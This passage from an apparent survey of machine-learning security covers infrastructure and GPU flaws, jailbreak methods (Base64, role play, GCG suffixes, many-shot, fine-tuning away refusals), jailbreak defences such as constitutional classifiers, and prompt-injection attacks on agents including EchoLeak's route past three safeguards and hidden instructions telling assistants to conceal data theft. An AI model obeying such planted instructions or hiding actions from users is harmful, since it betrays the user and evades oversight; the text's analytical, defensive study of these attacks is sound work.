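Unlike the flaw in the spam filter, this one was easy to register and repair. It affected a fixed range of versions, a test could show whether the attacker's code ran, and a patch stopped it for everyone who installed it.

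#### An open door to the cluster

Ray is a free program that spreads machine learning work over many computers. Anyone who can reach its control page can submit a job, because by default it does not ask for a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it told customers to run Ray only on a closed network. The flaw still received an entry in the CVE register, CVE-2023-48022, but the entry was marked as disputed, and many security scanners did not report the flaw.

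In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign, which it called ShadowRay, that had been exploiting exposed Ray servers for about seven months. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites it as a leading example of what missing authentication can do. The intruders used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, and could reach the models, data and passwords on them. Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether a server is open to the internet. Ray was working as its makers intended, so there was no bug in the usual sense to patch, and each customer had to secure its own servers. Two respondents to the 2022 survey had reported similar thefts of computing resources. When 28 organizations were asked about their fears years before that, none named software.

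#### Leaks and faults in graphics memory

Large models run on graphics processors, which can have security flaws of their own. LeftoverLocals, which the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969, affected some processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast area of memory after a program used it, so the next program could read the leftover data. On one AMD card, a single question to a 7-billion-parameter language model left about 181 megabytes, enough for a second user of the same machine to reconstruct the model's answer. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their devices, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory.

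Memory faults can also change a model without anyone editing its files. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer on an Nvidia A6000 card. They read certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference changed a bit in a neighbouring row. Computers often store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, in which some bits hold an exponent, as in scientific notation. Changing the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such change reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

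The attacker needs to run programs on the same card as the victim, which is possible on some shared servers. Nvidia recommends switching on error correction, which can repair single changed bits but uses some memory and slows machine learning by up to about 10%.

### Inputs that waste computing power

Availability attacks can also use the model itself. In *Sponge Examples*, published at a security conference in 2021, Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs that made a model use as much energy or time as possible. The inputs they found raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200, with the largest increases on language models.

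The amount of computation a language model does depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. Common words are often a single token, but the software splits an unfamiliar string of letters into many, so a short nonsense message can take as much computation as a long sensible one. The model also compares each token with the others, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. An attacker who can't see inside the model can still find inputs that slow it down by trying many strings, keeping the slowest and combining them into new candidates.

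Image classifiers process the same number of pixels every time, so an attacker has less scope to increase their energy use. The attacker has to target hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and searches for images that produce fewer zeros inside the network. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues found that 34.3% of practitioners used energy-saving methods and another 24% sometimes did. This makes the threat plausible, but nobody had tested whether an attack on one such method would also work on another.

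Models that reason in writing before they answer have made the problem worse, because an attacker can now lengthen the reasoning as well as the answer. In the attack that increased reasoning up to 46 times, which Iyer and colleagues include in their audit, the attacker hides a difficult but harmless puzzle in a web page the model will consult. The model solves the puzzle before it answers, and the user notices only a delay.

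The operator notices the bill. Suppose that a service answers a million questions a day with 500 tokens of reasoning each, at $10 per million tokens. The reasoning costs $5,000 a day. If every question triggered the full 46-fold increase, it would cost $230,000. (The prices and volumes are invented, and a real attacker would affect only the questions that led to the planted page.)

A limit on tokens or computing time per question limits the damage, and Shumailov and colleagues proposed a similar limit on energy. The right limit is hard to choose because some legitimate questions need a lot of reasoning. If the operator sets it at ten times the average, an attacker can still make each affected question use ten times the usual tokens or computing time, and users whose problems need more than that get no answer.

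## From late 2022: jailbreaks of language models

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests before releasing it in November 2022, and users soon shared prompts on social media that got around the refusals. Researchers then took up these attacks, called jailbreaks, which became by far the most common kind in Iyer and colleagues' audit. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which causes a mistake, a jailbreak gets a language model to do something it may do well but was trained not to do. The attacker therefore looks for gaps in that training.

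### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, some of it harmful. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a scoring model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If people prefer a refusal when a user asks for a poison recipe, a refusal scores higher than the recipe.

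InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, had an objective of roughly this form:

maximise: score − β · (distance from the earlier model) + γ · (fit to ordinary text)

The distance term keeps the model from producing odd text that happens to score well, and the last term preserves its general language ability. Both terms also pull the model back towards the way it wrote before it learned to refuse.

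### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two flaws in this kind of training. They called the first competing objectives. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model's earlier training favours continuing the answer. Another version of the attack forbids the words that refusals usually contain.

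The second flaw, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. Large models learn to read Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, because it is common on the web. Safety training probably included few harmful requests in Base64, so a model can understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

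Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer. The results are historical because both companies have long since replaced the models.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
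| Neutral opening, for comparison | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the language of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed, for comparison | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The comparison rows are the best evidence for competing objectives, because they change only the part of the prompt that should matter. But across 32 requests to GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded 7 times and the neutral one twice, a difference that could be chance. The result for the ban on refusal language, 8 successes to 0, is more convincing.

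The best evidence for mismatched generalization is a comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it could not decode Base64. GPT-4 could, so its greater ability made it vulnerable to this attack.

The two causes are hard to separate. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, encoding only the answer worked 6% of the time, and encoding both worked 34% of the time. If the only problem were that safety training had missed encoded requests, also encoding the answer should have made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, which is also why an agreeable opening works.

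They could not inspect either company's training, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Such combinations are clearly powerful, but those that exploit both causes, as the strongest ones in 2023 did, are weak evidence for one cause over the other.

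Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, and later evidence supports them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack. It found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

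### Role play, codes and automated search

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to speak as a character without restrictions. The popular prompt in the table above also worked on GPT-4 for 86% of another 317 requests, but never on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Persuasion is similar, but the user gives a false reason for the request, such as teaching or research.

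Base64 is one of many ways to disguise a request, all of which work only if the model can still understand it. Users have also tried ciphers, misspellings, harmless-sounding synonyms and translation into other languages, and some have split a request into pieces for the model to put back together.

These methods took human ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker chooses an agreeable opening for the answer, made up of the tokens t₁ to t_H, and looks for a suffix s that makes this opening as likely as possible after the request x:

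minimise over s: L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x, s)

The probability that the model produces the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, that is about 0.1%. If the suffix raises each probability to 0.9, it becomes about 35%. The attacker doesn't specify the rest of the answer, assuming that a model that starts by agreeing will continue.

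An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token outright. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single-token replacements, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would help and shortlists 256 for each position. It then tests 512 candidates drawn at random from the shortlists and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps. To find a suffix that worked on many requests, they minimized the total loss over 25 of them.

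A suffix computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model, made that model comply with 84% of 100 new requests. The researchers could not see the gradients of closed models, so they computed suffixes on open models and tried them on the closed ones with 388 requests.

| Model (2023) | Request alone | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
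| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The success rates in the last column allow the attacker several tries. No single suffix did better than 34.5% on GPT-4, and for PaLM 2 the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers complied. They suggest that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The attack transferred poorly to Claude 2. Even so, an attacker with no access to a closed model's parameters could often jailbreak it with text computed on other models.

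### Longer prompts, repeated attempts and other media

Models that accept long prompts are also vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024 and Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) describe in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. The attacker fills the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. Developers can't easily remove this weakness because it comes from one of a language model's most useful abilities, following examples in a prompt.

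An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

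Real attempts may not be independent. A model that always answers one request in a hundred and always refuses the other 99 also has an average failure rate of 1%, but repeating a refused request would never help. Attackers therefore vary the wording, as Ahmed and colleagues did to extract books from models that at first refused. AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, automates this work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of questions and prompts to an unnamed system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

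Images and sound give attackers more ways to disguise a request. The 2024 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* applies Wei and colleagues' two causes to models that take images. If a model's safety training used mostly typed text, the model may answer a request in a picture or recording that it would refuse in text. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also compute changes to an image's pixels that jailbreak the model, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023.

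### Training the refusals away

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. This is much easier than teaching it the subject, because the model already contains the knowledge. AISI reports that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. The user can also switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't control. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, says models with published parameters are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

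Closed models can have the same problem if the developer sells further training as a service. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to poison GPT-3.5-turbo. A developer can inspect its customers' training data, but harmful examples can be hard to recognise, as with other poisoned data.

A more basic remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that later training has nothing to uncover. AISI cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precisely it works in practice.

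### What counts as a success

The simplest automatic grader searches an answer for common refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. This can greatly overstate how often a jailbreak works. Wei and colleagues tested ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests and refused 22%. The other 62% of its answers were unclear, usually because it had misread the cipher. By counting the unclear answers as successes, a grader that looked only for refusals could have reported a success rate of 78%. For Claude v1.3, it could have reported 94%, when the true rate was 3%.

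A jailbroken model's answers can also be on topic but useless, because a novice who followed them would often go wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's ability by applying them to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

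Stricter graders therefore check an answer against a list of the facts and steps it should contain. Human experts can also judge the answers, but this is slow, so researchers mostly use a language model instead.

Hong and colleagues, in another systematization (*SoK*) paper, tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models with 100 harmful requests. When they had the model grader reassess the same answers using a different description of the forbidden behaviour, the success rates changed. Excluding a single attack could also reverse the ranking of whole families of attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless the paper also specifies the model, its settings and the grader.

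### Training and filters as defences

The obvious response to a known jailbreak is to train the model to refuse it. This worked for role play on Claude v1.3, but the model also refused a harmless request that used the same role play. At least one other method still got a harmful answer to every test request. Newer training methods are broader, and some teach a model to reason about the developer's rules before it answers. These methods still need to be tested by attackers who know about them. Researchers who retested twelve published defences in 2025 got past most of them.

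Another approach is to check the conversation with separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. This makes attacks harder, because a disguise that gets past the model may not get past a classifier trained on disguised requests. But the classifier has to be able to interpret whatever the main model can. A simple filter that can't decode Base64 will miss a harmful conversation conducted in it.

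#### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a pair of such classifiers at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model that did not refuse harmful requests then wrote example prompts and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, added known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result.

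Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of forbidden requests in a subject. A would-be weapon maker has many questions and can't check the answers, so a trick that works once is of limited use. In the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model, or more than six at a similar level of detail.

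The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95% in automated tests. It refused an extra 0.38% of real users' traffic, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. These increases are reasonable, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they are not direct evidence for the later version.

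#### The later versions

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the paired design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code words, which looked innocent to an output classifier that was not given the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the question. This took 50% more computation than the pair, so they added a smaller classifier to screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

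The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the language model has already computed. At each token it multiplies the model's internal activations ψ by learned weights W, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

The probe needed almost no extra computing. The system averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token would not stop an answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the scores from both.

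The next table compares the four systems. A "high-risk" attack is one that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (pair = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
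| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported, but the gain in security is less certain because attackers found so few successful methods. At the pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions, payments and protected model also changed between tests.

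Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Paid attackers had also failed to find one for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version's result therefore depends heavily on who has tried to break it.

### Effort and protection in 2026

Independent tests in late 2025 and 2026 still found every system tested vulnerable. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under normal use, but all the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar unprotected model.

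The attacks do take longer. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours to develop a new method for the later one, about 40 times the effort. The comparison covers one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it is not an average for the industry. Davies describes a single model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

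It is also hard to estimate how much effort a criminal would need from the hours experts spend finding a jailbreak. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. An outsider without that help would probably take much longer. But once someone has published a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes if the developer hasn't yet blocked it.

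Requests for help with hacking are harder to block than requests about biological weapons, because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent. In May 2026 The Star reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the GPT-5.6 system card (OpenAI's own safety report) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release. OpenAI blocked the methods AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

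OpenAI says its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside testing. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as high risk. A model could easily become more robust by refusing more requests of every kind, but OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic's recent models show how hard that balance is to strike in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers that pass hacking requests to a less capable model, so a security engineer wrongly flagged as an attacker still gets some help. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with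 that model, while measured resistance to attack changed little.

AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all of it. The delay gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It may be short, because the cost of building a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. The delay ends when someone releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, or publishes its parameters.

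## 2023 to 2026: prompt injection and attacks on agents

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts hostile text in a web page, email or file that the model reads while answering a user's ordinary request. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave. Indirect injections became much more dangerous once developers gave language models access to private mail and to tools that can act on it.

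### One stream of text

An application usually builds its prompt from several sources, such as the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens. A developer can mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks. But the marks are only more tokens that influence the prediction, and nothing in the model prevents it from following instructions contained in a document.

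The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous. A developer can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

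### How an email can steal a file

Suppose that Maria's AI assistant can read her mail, search her company's files and send messages. An outsider sends her an email that looks like a supplier's notice about invoices. The outsider has included a line in white text on a white background, instructing any assistant that reads the email to find the latest salary spreadsheet, send it to the "supplier" and leave this out of its answer.

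Nothing happens until Maria asks for a summary of her unread mail. The assistant then fetches the messages and adds their text to its prompt, including the attacker's instruction, which she can't see. If the model treats that instruction as part of her request, it calls the search tool, finds the spreadsheet and calls the email tool to send it. Maria gets an accurate summary and has no reason to suspect an attack.

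Every tool worked correctly. The search ran with Maria's permissions, and the assistant is supposed to send email. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using powers that the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

Maria and the colleagues whose salaries leaked are victims here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect her, because sending a spreadsheet is proper when she asks for it. The model would have to identify who gave the instruction. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak makes a malicious request look harmless, while a prompt injection makes ordinary input look like an instruction from the system. In a direct prompt injection,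 the user is again the attacker, but the target is the operator's instructions.

### From direct to indirect attacks

The first studies, in 2022, examined direct attacks. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro tested 35 kinds of application that a developer could build on OpenAI's models. They tried to make each one either print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job, which they called goal hijacking, or reveal the operator's instructions, which they called prompt leaking. The attacks were simple. For instance, a user of a spell-checking application could submit text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

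Prompt leaking still works well. Wu and colleagues attacked the most popular custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure and publish in OpenAI's store. Their success rate was over 80% for extracting the developers' instructions and 100% for extracting the contents of custom tools and uploaded files. Developers should therefore assume that users can read anything in the instructions or the uploaded files.

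In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. They observed that people had until then mostly attacked their own copy of a model or a public chatbot, and showed that an attacker could target other people's models through the content those models read. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

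The hostile text could also arrive by email, in a code library that a programming assistant uses, or in an image. A short instruction could make the model fetch a longer one, which makes the attack harder to spot. Greshake and colleagues also described a worm, in which an assistant reads a hostile email and sends copies of it to the user's contacts, whose assistants do the same. The attacker needs little technical skill and often only has to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps.

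Their examples were qualitative, and several ran on test applications they had built with GPT-4. The examples showed that the attack was possible, but researchers still needed a way to measure how often it worked.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to test prompt injection against agents in four simulated workplaces, where an agent works with email and files, a Slack chat service, a travel agency or a bank account. The workplaces have 97 ordinary tasks in total, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four workplaces together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairs above 900.

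After each run, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

The main attack was a message, supposedly from the user, with instructions to do the attacker's task before the original one. It succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time when the message used the correct names of the user and the model, and about half as often when a name was wrong. The attack's success rate reached 92% in the Slack workplace, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read. But the attack never achieved one travel goal, to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, because the agent often did only one of the two.

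More capable models were generally easier to attack in these tests. Weak models often obeyed the planted text but failed to carry out the attacker's task. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent, so the benchmark also reports how many ordinary tasks it completes. In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of these ordinary tasks, even without an attack.

### Two public competitions

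AgentDojo came with a few fixed attacks, but real attackers can adapt. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has since held two large competitions in which people tried to hijack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

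| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, direct attacks | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Success rate, indirect attacks | 27.1% | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

In the first competition, indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, with indirect attacks succeeding 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. This suggests that developers had trained their models mainly to resist hostile users and had given less attention to attacks contained in documents.

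The lower rates in the second competition do not show that agents became safer, because the two competitions measured success differently. The first divided successes by the number of user sessions, while the second divided them by the number of all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. In most of the second competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

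Better evidence of progress comes from a test that ran 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition against several models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the set includes attacks that participants had developed against the older one. But these make up at most about a seventh of the set, so they can't explain the whole difference.

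Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. Larger Claude models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, but across all the models there was no statistically significant link between ability and resistance.

A rate of 0.5% can understate the risk, because an attacker who finds a text that works can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One participant told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, using a template that worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

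However, participants had advantages a real attacker would lack. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single chance. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, though reasoning seemed to help the one model they tested with and without it.

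### Attacks on products

#### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, leak a company's internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three safeguards.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections in incoming text. The researchers got their email past this classifier by wording it as a request to its human recipient, for example to compile confidential project files. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive details into a web address and include that address in the answer.

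Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites, but it missed a format in which the address comes at the end of the text instead of beside the link. The employee would still have had to click the link to send the data, so the researchers used the same format for an image, which the program displaying the answer tries to load automatically. Loading the image sends its address, including the data inside it, to the site that hosts the image.

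The last safeguard allowed images only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's site wasn't on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address given to it, and this service passed the request on to the attacker. In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Only the first safeguard was meant to recognise an injection. The other two were ordinary controls on what leaves the system, and either one would have stopped the automatic leak if it had worked. A company can therefore limit the damage even when it can't stop the model from following planted instructions.

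Microsoft deployed a fix for EchoLeak in May 2025 and published the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to take data from a commercial product, but only the researchers who reported the flaw are known to have used it this way.

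#### Other demonstrations

ShadowLeak, also a 2025 demonstration, worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address with that data in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

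Agents that browse the web read text written by strangers. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave showed that a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment could make Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from Perplexity, hand over a user's email address and login code. Attackers can reach coding agents through comments, configuration files and proposed changes to a program. The second competition had 15 coding scenarios, including one in which attackers tried to make an agent insert a backdoor instead of fixing a bug. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 4.8% for agents that use other tools.

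Many agents reach outside services through tool servers, programs that let them do things such as search a database. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs planted text in a public bug report on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent connected to GitHub's tool server read the report and then copied private information into a public page. The attack relied on the agent's permission to read both public and private material and to publish, not on malicious code in the tool server.

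#### Attacks in use

Criminals have used malicious tool servers and add-ons, but these attacks mostly resemble older software fraud. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, had started copying every message to an outside address. In February 2026 Koi reported more than 300 malicious add-ons in a public directory for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Most of them told users to install password-stealing software, falsely described as a requirement. Neither attack depended on confusing a model about whose instructions to follow.

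There is much less evidence of real attackers succeeding with prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) cites work that found injected instructions on public web pages. This shows that people are trying, but a planted instruction does no harm unless an agent with useful permissions reads and obeys it. Successful attacks would also be hard to find, because the attacker can tell the agent not to mention them and the agent's actions look like the user's own.

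### Training, filters and confirmation

Developers can train a model to give more weight to instructions from the operator and the user than to text from a document. The differences between models in the second competition suggest that training matters a great deal. But Dziemian and colleagues place one of those models, SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, in a group of openly published models that were generally less robust. Training can make successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

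Other defences change what the model reads. An application can put markers around untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Repeating the request worked fairly well in AgentDojo, but Debenedetti and colleagues expected an attacker to get around it by telling the model to ignore *later* instructions. A separate detector can search incoming text for injections. In AgentDojo, a detector cut the attack success rate to about 8% but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Attackers can also rephrase their text until a detector misses it, as the EchoLeak researchers did. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

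An agent can also ask the user before it does anything risky. This works if the questions are clear and rare. People who have to approve dozens of actions a day start doing so without reading, and a user who sees "Send the report to the supplier?" may not know that the address came from a hostile email. Dziemian and colleagues add that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long for a person to check.

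Limiting the agent's tools is more reliable. In one defence tested in AgentDojo, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and could use no others. An agent summarizing email could then read messages but not send them. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. This defence fails when the task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. It also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance.

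### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

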